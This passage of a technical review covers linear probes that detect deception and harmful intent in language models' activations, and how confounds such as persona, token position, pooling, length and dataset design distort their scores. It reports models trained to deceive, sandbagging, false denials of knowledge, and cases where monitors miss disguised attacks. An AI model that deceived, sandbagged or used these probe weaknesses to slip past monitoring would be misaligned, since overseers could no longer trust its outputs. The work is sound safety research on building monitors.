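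Jayabahu's game provides separate evidence for this kind of repair. The model should give the true value in ally rounds and its opposite in rival rounds. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it deceived the rival every time. A probe trained only on ally rounds then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival rounds, almost perfectly backwards. Training on both kinds of round raised this to 1.000. The mixed training set was about twice as large, and the prompt states the value, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Still, as with the harmful-intent probes that ranked prompts in reverse, a very low score did not mean that the information was missing. Both repairs also need examples in which the true answer is known but the setting calls for a false one, and developers may not have these for a model they have not yet caught deceiving anyone.

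### Honest text that looks deceptive

False alarms are a separate problem. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested for them with honest text that resembles deception. It used two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. In some tests the model was openly sarcastic or played a game of giving only wrong answers. In others it spoke as a character with limited knowledge, or recited, paraphrased or translated a deceptive line written by someone else.

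Both probes flagged 87 to 100 percent of the sarcastic replies, wrong-answer games and recitals. They flagged less than 36 percent of the paraphrases, the translations and the replies in the persona of an alien newly arrived on Earth. For replies in the persona of a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96 percent, and the one trained on instruction pairs flagged only 4 percent.

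These results are good evidence that the probes don't isolate an intention to deceive, but they don't show which other features cause the false alarms. Sarcastic replies and wrong answers are false statements, so a detector of falsehood would flag them too. The alien's sample reply correctly names Russia as the largest country, while the peasant's claims that the human eye can see evil spirits, so the difference between the characters may be partly due to whether their replies are true. The recital prompts tell the model that it is an actor giving a fabricated excuse, so either the theme of deception or the acting could have set off the probes. Gupta and colleagues measured false alarms at a fixed threshold and averaged scores over the whole reply, and other settings might have given lower rates. They limit their conclusions to these probes and conditions.

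Honest denials of knowledge cause similar problems for probes made from personas. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built directions by averaging a model's activations while it played several deceptive characters and subtracting the average for honest ones. They tested these directions on a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. A direction built from characters who hide their knowledge flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", whether it was true or false. The team then compared 78 lies and 112 honest denials by Llama 3.3 70B that all used the same sentence. At the middle layer, none of the persona directions separated the lies from the honest denials better than random directions could.

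They had more success with a direction that involves no persona or instruction to lie. They asked 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, inserted the same denial after each, and subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. However, the two sets of questions differed enough that a text classifier could tell them apart 95 percent of the time. With a second set of questions, written in matched pairs to reduce this difference, the direction still met all the criteria the team had set in advance.

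### Whose belief decides what counts as a lie

Whether a false answer given in character counts as a lie depends on the definition. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. On this definition, the persona's belief is a nuisance factor. On another definition, a lie is a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief, so the probe should follow the persona's belief. On a third, a lie is a statement the model makes to try to mislead someone.

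| Reply | Contradicts the assistant's belief | Contradicts the speaker's belief | Tries to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat-earther persona calls the Earth flat | Yes | No | No |
| The same persona calls the Earth a globe | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A player gives a wrong answer in a wrong-answers game | Yes | Yes | No |
| An assistant falsely denies knowing an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether an alarm is correct can depend on the definition used. Gupta and colleagues count an alarm on the wrong-answers game as a false positive, but under the default-belief definition it is a correct detection. A low score on one team's benchmark therefore does not necessarily count against a probe built for the other team's purpose.

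Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons, because a user who receives false medical advice may come to the same harm whether or not the model was in character. Al Zami and colleagues cite an argument that a model could deceive people by switching to a persona that does not know the answer, so that no persona ever lies. The definition also covers this case. However, a monitor built on it will also flag fiction and satire, unless another component filters them out.

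A developer who worries about strategic deception needs a definition closer to the third, and role-play is poor training data for a probe based on it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that models readily play deceptive characters, so examples are easy to produce, but it is unclear whether the deception in them is strategic. They draw an analogy to a stick insect, whose body misleads predators without any strategy on the insect's part. To call behaviour strategic, a researcher has to know what the model would have done under other circumstances.

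The Nora test can show whether a probe tracks the facts (a score near 1) or Nora's beliefs (a score near 0). The probe trained on facts in chat format scored 0.791 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. Because the same training recipe produced opposite results on different models, a developer has to run the test on each model.

The default-belief definition also assumes that the model still represents the facts while it plays a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this by having models play historical figures such as Darwin and probing falsehoods that were accepted in their time. A persona prompt changed what the model stated but had little effect on how a truth probe scored the falsehoods. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the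 average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

A more intensive method, which trains a character's outlook into the model, raised the scores by 0.124. After this training, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62 percent of the time when challenged, compared with 14 percent after the lighter fine-tuning. These probes may partly track how plausible a statement is, and they scored statements in the user's turn instead of the model's own answers. Even so, the results suggest that default belief is a reasonable reference point for a persona set by a prompt. After heavier training, the model's own beliefs may have changed, and a developer would have to decide whether to measure lies against the beliefs of the new model or the original.

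## Token position, averaging and length

A label such as "deceptive" or "harmful" usually applies to a whole prompt or reply, but a language model computes a separate activation for every token. A probe therefore has to use the activation from one token or combine those from many (pooling). Either way, the probe's score can depend on a token's position or the length of the text.

### Where the probe reads

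*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + r(c,t)

Here μ is the average activation over all texts and positions, pos(t) is the average at position t minus μ, ctx(c) is the average for text c minus μ, and r(c,t) is the remainder. Suppose a researcher reads activations at position 40 for lies and at position 15 for honest answers. The difference-of-means direction then contains pos(40) − pos(15) as well as any effect of lying.

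How much token position matters depends on the model. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) trained linear classifiers on a small model's activations to predict which of 16 position ranges each activation came from, and the classifiers were far from perfect. But telling position 40 from position 15 is easier than choosing among 16 ranges.

Activations at later tokens carry more information because a model computes each one from the current token and those before it. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear classifiers for ordinary task labels were 47 to 57 percent accurate at the 30th token from the end and 82 to 90 percent at the final token.

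The identity of the token matters too. If honest replies end in a full stop and deceptive ones in an answer letter, a last-token probe can separate them without any information about deception. One way to avoid this is to read activations at a chat-template marker that follows every text. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared three such markers at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's. On Gemma 3 27B, probes for the model's preferences did almost equally well at all three, with correlations within 0.01 of each other. Averaging over the task's own tokens did visibly worse.

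Applying a probe at a fixed marker token removes only differences in the token itself. The marker's activation still contains information about the preceding text, possibly including its format and length. That information is also incomplete. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as compressed and filtered, and argues that pooling over a sequence can recover signal that no single position retains.

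### Averaging over tokens

The simplest form of pooling averages the scores of all the tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that chat-template tokens diluted this average when they trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise high-stakes situations. These tokens made up 53 percent of a training example and were the same in both classes, so Bajwa and Poesio left them out.

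Dilution distorts comparisons most when texts differ in length. Suppose the template adds 20 tokens that score 0. A harmful prompt of 10 tokens that average 1.0 then scores 10/30, or 0.33. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens that average 0.4 also scores 0.33 (40/120), so including the template in the average removes a large difference between the two prompts.

However, dropping every template token can discard useful signal. Template tokens before the content have the same activations in every prompt, but the activations of those after it vary with the content. In the study of preferences, the markers after the user's message carried the strongest signal.

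Whether averaging over tokens beats reading the last token depends on where the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio tested their high-stakes probes on real conversations, where the evidence can be anywhere. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 with averaging and about 0.69 with the last token. For sycophancy, they used short replies that share a template and differ mainly in the final word, which either repeats the user's false belief or corrects it. On these replies, the last-token probes did better, with a best AUROC of 0.879 on a new subject, and the averaged probes did worst. But a last-token probe may detect only that the reply repeats the user's claim. The training data included honest agreements to discourage this, but Bajwa and Poesio did not test separately whether the probes could tell honest agreement from sycophancy.

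For deception, Parrack found in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost* that averaging over the full reply worked better than reading single tokens. The probes detected deception well in whole replies but poorly in individual statements, so a good average can hide a failure to locate the deception within the reply. But Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* page lists cases where the average score was wrong even though the individual token scores were reasonable.

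### One test, two sets of tokens

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instruction pair explained more than two thirds of the variance in performance, and the choice of tokens was among the factors that accounted for the rest. Token choice had a large effect in the second of two 2026 experiments by another researcher, who reused three of Apollo Research's deception datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

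The researcher ran these texts through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, averaged the activations over each reply and trained logistic regressions. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 tests on a different dataset from the training one, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging replies mostly backwards in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273.

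These results do not refute the much higher scores Apollo reported for Llama 3.3 70B, and the researcher does not claim they do. The 70B model wrote all the replies, so the small models were processing another model's deception. Format may also have affected the results, since the role-play replies are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging replies are structured multiple-choice answers.

The second experiment tested whether the effect of format depends on which tokens the probe averages. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the researcher replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence giving only the selected answer. They trained one role-play probe on averages over the whole reply and another on averages over its last four tokens. The table shows both probes' AUROCs on 912 sandbagging examples.

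| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The fixed sentence raised one score and lowered the other by a similar amount. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95 percent interval of 0.350 to 0.448. It was 0.395 after the researcher corrected an error in the code that formatted the training replies.

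The researcher is right not to conclude that format alone caused the reversed rankings, that the probes represent deceptive intent, or that the effect holds in other model families. The fixed sentence removed the reply's reasoning as well as its layout, and in earlier trials, removing only the formatting tags had not meaningfully helped. On Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence barely changed the whole-reply score. The labels are also confounded with the question's source, which predicts them with an AUROC of 0.946, although the same pattern of changes appeared within each source.

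Even so, changing which tokens were averaged raised the score on the original replies from 0.221 (clearly reversed) to 0.577 (slightly better than chance). An AUROC for a deception probe is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens the probe used.

### Taking the highest score

A probe can instead take the highest score of any token. This suits evidence that occupies only a few tokens, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each token in a harmless text exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

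1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, this is 9.5 percent for a text of 100 tokens and 63 percent for one of 1,000.

If a probe scores each reply by its highest token score, longer replies tend to score higher, so a length difference between classes can look like a signal of deception. Suppose deceptive replies have 1,000 tokens, honest ones have 100, and all token scores are drawn independently from the same distribution. In a random pair of replies, each of the 1,100 tokens is equally likely to have the highest score, so the deceptive reply scores higher with probability 1,000/1,100. The AUROC is therefore about 0.91, even though the token scores contain no information about deception.

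Neighbouring tokens in real text tend to have similar scores, so they are not independent. If every ten tokens count as one independent chance of a false alarm, the false-alarm rates fall to 1.0 and 9.5 percent. The AUROC remains 0.91, because it depends only on the ratio of the two lengths.

Averaging has the opposite weakness. A harmful request of 200 tokens inside a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/4,500 of the average.

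### Long prompts in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) ran into both problems with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts to train the probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash and to choose the thresholds, then tested the probes on very long prompts that consisted mostly of code from software repositories. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones contained an attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Prompts in both classes were long, so the probes could not tell them apart by length.

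| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | Highest score for each of several learned scorers, summed | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 scorers | The same | 0.0% | 82.1% |
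| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve | Design found by automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | Average with learned weights | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Except for the two linear probes, every probe in the table passes each activation through a small neural network before combining tokens, so it is not strictly linear.

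An attention probe can in principle give most of the weight to the few tokens that matter, but the weights have to sum to one. If one harmful token has 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, it receives 75 percent of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but 0.3 percent in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. In Kramár and colleagues' results, this probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, which contradicts their statement that it raises too many false alarms on long prompts.

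MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, avoids this dilution by taking maximums, at the price of more false alarms. Rolling attention is a compromise. Within each window of ten tokens, it computes

v̄ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

where vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ its learned weight, and it reports the highest v̄ in the prompt. Text outside the window can't dilute the result, and a single stray token has less influence than it would on a plain maximum, unless its weight is very large.

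The probe's false-alarm rate was 0.7 percent on short harmless prompts and 1.2 percent on long ones. If tokens were independent, the increase in length alone would have raised the rate to about 47 percent, even if the short prompts had been 10,000 tokens long. Most ordinary code probably never scores near this probe's threshold. But with the 20-scorer MultiMax, the rate rose from 1.1 to 82 percent. A builder therefore has to measure false alarms at realistic lengths and cannot work them out from short prompts.

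Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but training cost 22 times as much. The resulting probe had an overall error of 2.38 percent, a weighted average over nine test sets. Rolling attention and the best design from AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search system, came close, at 2.64 and 2.53 percent, although they were trained only on short prompts. These new designs helped less with other kinds of change. For example, rolling attention missed 42 percent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

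The new designs offered no advantage when training and test data matched. On 12 ordinary classification datasets with Gemma 2 9B, the median AUROC was 0.975 for attention probes and 0.969 for versions that used MultiMax.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) extends this work with probes that score a conversation token by token. Some average the scores over a recent window, while others use a recurrent network to carry information forward from earlier messages. A monitor that can raise an alarm at any token in effect takes the maximum score over the conversation, so longer conversations still give it more chances to raise a false alarm.

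### Length before the first word

Reading activations at the same position in every example does not necessarily remove the influence of length, because activations contain information about text the model has not yet written. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict a reply's total length from activations at the prompt's last token. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On natural-language datasets, the probe's average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always guessing the dataset's median length.

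On school mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's predictions of reply length were off by 42.3 tokens on average, compared with 58.7 for guessing the median. Perfect prediction is impossible because the model's replies to the same prompt vary in length. When the team sampled ten replies to each prompt, each reply differed from the median of the others by 34.8 tokens on average. The probe therefore achieved about 69 percent of the possible improvement over guessing the median.

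A regression on the prompt's words and length achieved half of the probe's improvement, so some of the information the probe uses is probably just the type of question. Merzouk and colleagues excluded replies that reached the 1,024-token limit, which removed about a third of the replies in one dataset.

If a model's lies tend to be shorter than its honest answers, a deception probe might separate the two by expected length before the model has written anything. Cutting all the replies to their first 20 tokens might not help, since activations partway through a reply also contained information about how much was left. Merzouk and colleagues did not study deception, so it is unclear how much published deception probes rely on expected length.

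A feature that seems to measure meaning can instead track length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" to predict whether Qwen3-8B had answered mathematics problems correctly. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a regression removed the effect of output length. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, including hedging words. A probe that seems to detect hesitation could also be detecting length.

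### What padding controls

Length cannot explain every result. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes did far better than prompt length alone, which performed close to chance. The padding test in *Rift* is weaker evidence against length as an explanation, because it used only 20 facts and one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it measured residual rank instead of using a linear probe.

Residual rank treats a text's activations as a matrix with one row per token and measures how much of the matrix lies outside its eight strongest directions. Longer text tends to raise it. Repeating "Note:" before the honest prompts to make them as long as the lying prompts raised the honest prompts' average from 0.160 to 0.179, while the lies averaged 0.238. This padding may have understated the effect of length, because repeated tokens are likely to add similar rows, whereas the role-play instruction in the lying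 prompts adds varied ones.

Padding only one class to match lengths creates a new confound for a trained probe. *Rift* trained a probe on English lies and tested it on four other languages, padding every honest prompt from an average of about 43 tokens to 73. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000, but only the honest prompts contained filler, so the filler predicted the label perfectly in both training and testing. The padding rules out token count as an explanation for the score, but the probe could have detected the filler instead.

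Padding can also disrupt the activations. With the same padding, the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen2.5 and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. *Rift* does not establish whether this happened because the original score depended on length or because the padding distorted Phi-3's activations.

Repeated filler can equalise the number of tokens and the position of the final one, but not vocabulary, the variety of the text or the presence of a role-play instruction. A better control would give the honest prompts a role-play instruction of similar length that asks for true answers. If filler is unavoidable, it should be varied and appear in both classes. Matching lengths when collecting the data avoids the need for filler.

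### Choosing which tokens to read

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines most of the pooling rules in common use. The choice of rule should depend on where in the text the evidence is likely to be and how long the texts will be when the probe is deployed.

| Rule | Suitable when | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the text | The evidence is in the final words | Detects punctuation or an answer letter |
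| Fixed marker after the text | The label concerns the text as a whole | Loses detail from earlier tokens, and can still reflect format or expected length |
| Mean over all tokens | Every text has a similar length and template | Score changes with the share of template tokens |
| Mean over content tokens | The evidence is spread through the text | Misses a short harmful passage in a long text |
| Maximum | A few tokens are enough to decide | False alarms increase with length |
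| Highest rolling mean | The evidence forms a short continuous passage | Misses evidence scattered over a long text |
| Learned attention | Texts in use are as long as those in training | Weights learned on short texts fail on long ones |

Whichever rule the builder chooses, they can check it for length effects by comparing scores with token counts among harmless texts. These texts all have the same label, so any trend must come from length or from something that varies with it, such as topic. The builder should then repeat the check at the text lengths expected in use and set the threshold at those lengths.

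## Building training data that separates the label from nuisance factors

Researchers can often remove a confound they find during the audit by collecting or selecting the training data differently. This is usually safer than correcting the activations later, because it doesn't require a model of how the nuisance factor changes them. The table ranks five designs roughly from strongest to weakest.

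| Design | What the builder does | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | Collects equal numbers of prompts for every combination of label and nuisance factor | Combinations double with each two-valued factor | Poor substitutes fill the unnatural combinations |
| Matched pairs | Writes two versions of each prompt that differ only in the label | Writing and checking every pair | All pairs share one edit, and the probe detects the edit |
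| Matching on a measured factor | Selects prompts so that both classes have, say, the same spread of lengths | Discarded prompts | Unmeasured factors still differ |
| Reweighting | Keeps every prompt but counts rare combinations more | Noisier estimates | Empty combinations stay empty |
| Varied styles | Adds prompts in many tones, layouts or languages | Generating the variants | The added styles resemble each other |

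### Crossing and pairing

Crossing the label with format, length and topic, each with two values, gives 16 combinations, or 800 prompts at 50 per combination. If the factors' effects are additive, half of the combinations can be enough, as long as each factor stays balanced within each label.

Usually one or two combinations of label and nuisance factor are the hardest to fill well. In Devbunova's two-by-two design, the conversational test items were only a rough stand-in. Devbunova also rewrote only the user requests that suited a knowledge, science or maths question, so the rewritten requests cover a narrower range of subjects than the originals. Crossing format with label therefore introduced a difference in topic.

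Matched pairs have an advantage over crossing because anything the two versions share cancels in the subtraction, including factors nobody thought to measure. But if every pair is in the same format, researchers can't tell from them whether the direction works in other formats. The strongest design is to write matched pairs within each format and vary the edit that changes the label. This isn't possible for every label. An editor can make a harmless request harmful by changing a word, but can't turn a model's honest mistake into a lie without changing what the model believes.

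### Matching on a measured factor

Histogram matching, which Devbunova used for length, works on existing prompts. The researcher sorts one class into bins by the nuisance factor and draws the same number of prompts from each matching bin of the other class. If one class has too few prompts in a bin, the researcher drops prompts from the other class until the counts match.

Devbunova set the edges of the 30 bins at percentiles, which puts about 36 of the 1,076 benchmark items in each. Percentile bins are narrow where lengths are common and wide at the extremes, so the longest prompts can still differ in length within a bin. The length baseline is therefore worth running again after matching.

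Matching on length can also change other properties of the data. Devbunova's chat messages were typically shorter than the benchmark items, so matching favoured unusually long messages, which may contain pasted documents or code more often. Matching on several factors at once quickly uses up the available prompts, since 30 length bins and five topics make 150 combinations.

### One thousand prompts in two formats

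Suppose a builder has 1,000 prompts in two formats, with format and label closely linked.

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Format A | 450 | 50 |
| Format B | 50 | 450 |

A classifier that labels everything in format A as deceptive is right 90 percent of the time. In the formula β + γ(p₁ − p₀), p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, so a difference-of-means direction includes 80 percent of the format's effect.

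The simplest remedy, which *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines formally, is to randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest. Format is then unrelated to the label, but only 200 of the 1,000 prompts remain, 50 in each of the four groups.

Weighting keeps them. To make the four cells count equally, the builder gives each a total weight of 250. Each prompt in a large cell then has a weight of 250/450, or 0.556, and each prompt in a small cell has a weight of 250/50, or 5. The effective sample size is

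n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) = 1,000,000 / 2,778 = 360

If the noise is the same in every cell, the weighted difference of means is as precise as a difference of means from 360 prompts spread evenly over the cells. Its standard error is about 25 percent lower than the standard error from the 200 prompts left after cutting.

The small cells limit what weighting can achieve. For four equally weighted cells with n₁ to n₄ prompts, the effective sample size is also

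n_eff = 16 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄)

Adding prompts to the two large cells can't raise the effective sample size above 400, however many the builder adds. Adding just 50 prompts to each small cell raises it from 360 to 655. A builder who can add only a few prompts should therefore add them to the small cells, which hold the rare combinations of label and nuisance factor.

If both small cells are empty, the data are fully confounded, and weighting can't separate the label from the format. Apart from noise, the weighted average activation of the deceptive prompts exceeds that of the honest ones by β + γ whatever the weights, because the empty cells contain no examples to weight. If only one cell is empty, the builder can still compare honest and deceptive prompts within the other format, but that comparison gives no evidence about how the probe behaves in the format with the empty cell.

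### Weights and logistic regression

The figure of 360 is for a difference-of-means probe. Weighting may have much less effect on logistic regression. When activations have 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate 1,000 of them perfectly, however the researcher labels them. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that on separable data, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent converges to the same boundary with or without weights. This is the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and it depends on the prompts closest to it rather than on the weights.

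Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that when neural networks could separate the data, importance weights affected them early in training but less and less as training continued. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, restored some of the effect. However, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the same penalty made little difference on a very simple separable dataset. Most logistic-regression probes use this penalty, so importance weights probably affect them, but how much depends on the penalty's strength, which builders usually choose for other reasons.

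Cutting the large groups doesn't have this problem. In a toy example from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), cutting made the classifier drop the misleading feature, while reweighting worked only if training stopped at the right time. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for classifiers whose data come from several sources, cites a similar finding for models with many parameters relative to their data. Cutting discards prompts, but a builder can use more of them by repeating the cut with different random selections and averaging the resulting probes.

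### Splits that hold out whole sources

A random split puts prompts from the same template, topic or source into both the training set and the test set, so a probe that has learned to recognise a source can rely on the same cues in the test. A grouped split puts all prompts from a source into one set. Showing that a probe works on new templates requires holding out whole templates, and the same applies to topics. Both members of a matched pair should also go in the same set.

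In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared random splits with held-out datasets for probes that detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts in total, and Fomin merged them into 17 groups. With random splits, the AUROC was at least 0.996 on all four main models. When Fomin held out each group in turn and trained on the rest, the AUROC over all the held-out predictions fell to between 0.829 and 0.920.

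The drop in accuracy on datasets left out of training varied a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts was 94.5 percent when the probe had trained on other examples from the set and 69.1 percent when it had not. On another mixed set, it fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent.

A linear classifier on Llama's last-layer activations identified which of these sources a prompt came from 89.1 percent of the time. Since 11 of the 17 groups contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, the source is often enough to determine the label. But differences between sources may not explain the whole drop, since removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUROC. The AUROC on held-out data also combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, so it can fall because their scores are on different scales, even if each probe ranks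 its own test prompts well.

Giving small datasets more weight lowered accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the types of attack lowered it by 0.8 points. The empty cells in the worked example suggest that reweighting didn't help because it can't supply harmless prompts in the style of a dataset that has none.

A grouped split can be too easy when a held-out source is closely related to one still in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe flagged an average of 71.1 percent of their harmful requests. The rate fell to 44.6 percent when Fomin held out both together. Duplicates cause a similar leak. In Fomin's data, 10.5 percent of the examples were exact copies shared between datasets, all of them harmless examples. The builder should remove such copies before splitting the data.

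The builder should choose the layer on a separate group of sources, not on those held out for the final test. The number of groups matters more than the number of prompts, because a thousand prompts from five templates provide only five tests of whether a probe works on a new template.

### Training on several styles

Adding styles is the least controlled of the five designs because it doesn't balance any particular factor. It varies the conditions under which the label appears in the training data, so a feature tied to any one condition becomes less useful to the probe.

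Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under a system prompt that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. Logistic-regression probes on the last token of the answer had AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then tested the probes on eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. For two of the models, Kumar also trained new probes on the original data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The table gives average AUROCs for these two models.

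| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | Original | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Original only | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Original and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Original and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

On the larger model, the original probe performed at chance, averaging 0.485 over eight styles. After training on four styles, the probe averaged 0.983 on four others. The size of the improvement is a little uncertain because the two averages cover different sets of styles, and the four held-out styles may have been easier.

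Kumar concludes that the probes failed because their training data were narrow, not because the probes were linear. This is well supported for changes of style, since the repaired probe is also linear and a single direction was enough for the original data and all eight styles. Kumar rejects the idea of a single deception direction, partly because a classifier on the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most, had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five components gave more than 0.90. But a linear classifier on five components still amounts to one direction in the full activation space, and the result shows that this direction is not the first component.

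The unseen styles are a weaker test than "unseen" suggests. Six of the eight are playful or theatrical voices, so any split into two groups of four puts at least two of these in each group. The factual task and the instruction to answer honestly or falsely also stay the same across styles, and the instruction reveals the label in every one.

There is good evidence that the probes respond to the instruction to lie. Between 29 and 41 percent of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct, because the model didn't always manage to lie when told to. A probe that detected only false answers would score these like honest ones. If f is the share of correct answers among those labelled deceptive, such a probe's AUROC against Kumar's labels could be at most about 1 − f/2, or 0.80 to 0.86. The real probes scored far higher, so they must detect the instruction or an intention that follows from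 it. Style training seems to have made them robust to tone, but not to have made them detect lies.

Kumar's probes transferred less well when the kind of deception changed between factual questions, role-play and the MASK benchmark. Even after Kumar retrained them at the layer that suited the new data best, gaps of 0.336 AUROC on the 12B model and 0.425 on the 27B model remained. Kumar takes this as evidence that different kinds of deception lie along different directions. Training on several kinds might still help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transferred well to three held-out deception datasets when they used only a few well-chosen principal components. Some linear signal therefore seems to carry over, although an ordinary probe may not find it.

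A harder version of Kumar's test would hold out a whole type of variation, for instance by training on different tones and testing on different languages or layouts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* comes closer to this. When its researchers asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes prompts, the prompts relied too much on certain words. They then had GPT-4o invent varied situations before writing each one up in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also used a bag-of-words classifier to remove prompts dominated by telltale words such as "minor" and "trivial".

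The best probe trained on these synthetic prompts averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on outside development data, which included medical notes and conversations with tool use. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it further. But the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from both the training and the outside data, so real traffic is likely to be harder to classify.

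### Fingerprints of the rewriting model

Dataset builders often use a language model to change the format or style of a prompt, but this adds the model's own stylistic patterns to the text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that correctly identified which of five chat models had written a response 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Asking a separate group of four smaller models for plain text without formatting reduced accuracy only from 96.3 to 91.4 percent.

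Rewriting only one class makes the rewriter's style predict the label. Rewriting both classes with the same model removes this difference but may not remove stylistic differences that the classes already had. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased responses from five chat models, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified which model wrote the original 91.4 percent of the time. With summaries instead of paraphrases, accuracy fell to 58.1 percent, but a summary may also lose the content that the label depends on.

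Rewriting can also change what a text seems to reveal about its author. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers more often labeled rewritten texts' authors as older and as having stronger moral concerns. A probe for harmful intent might respond to similar changes, so a rewrite meant to alter only the format of a harmful request could also lower the probe's score for it.

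When generating text from scratch, the builder should use one model to write both classes. Sun and colleagues' classifiers could hardly distinguish responses that the same model had produced with different sampling methods. Their accuracy was at most 59.6 percent, where chance was 50. For existing text, the builder should put every cell through the rewriter, including those already in the right format. In a design like Devbunova's, DeepSeek-V3 would reword the benchmark questions as well as the user requests. The builder should also read a sample of the results, since Devbunova's rewriter sometimes added answers to the questions.

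### Answers the model did not write

Inserting a prepared answer into the conversation gives the builder full control over its wording and whether it is true. But the probed model is then processing an answer it didn't generate, and its activations may differ from those it has when it generates a lie itself.

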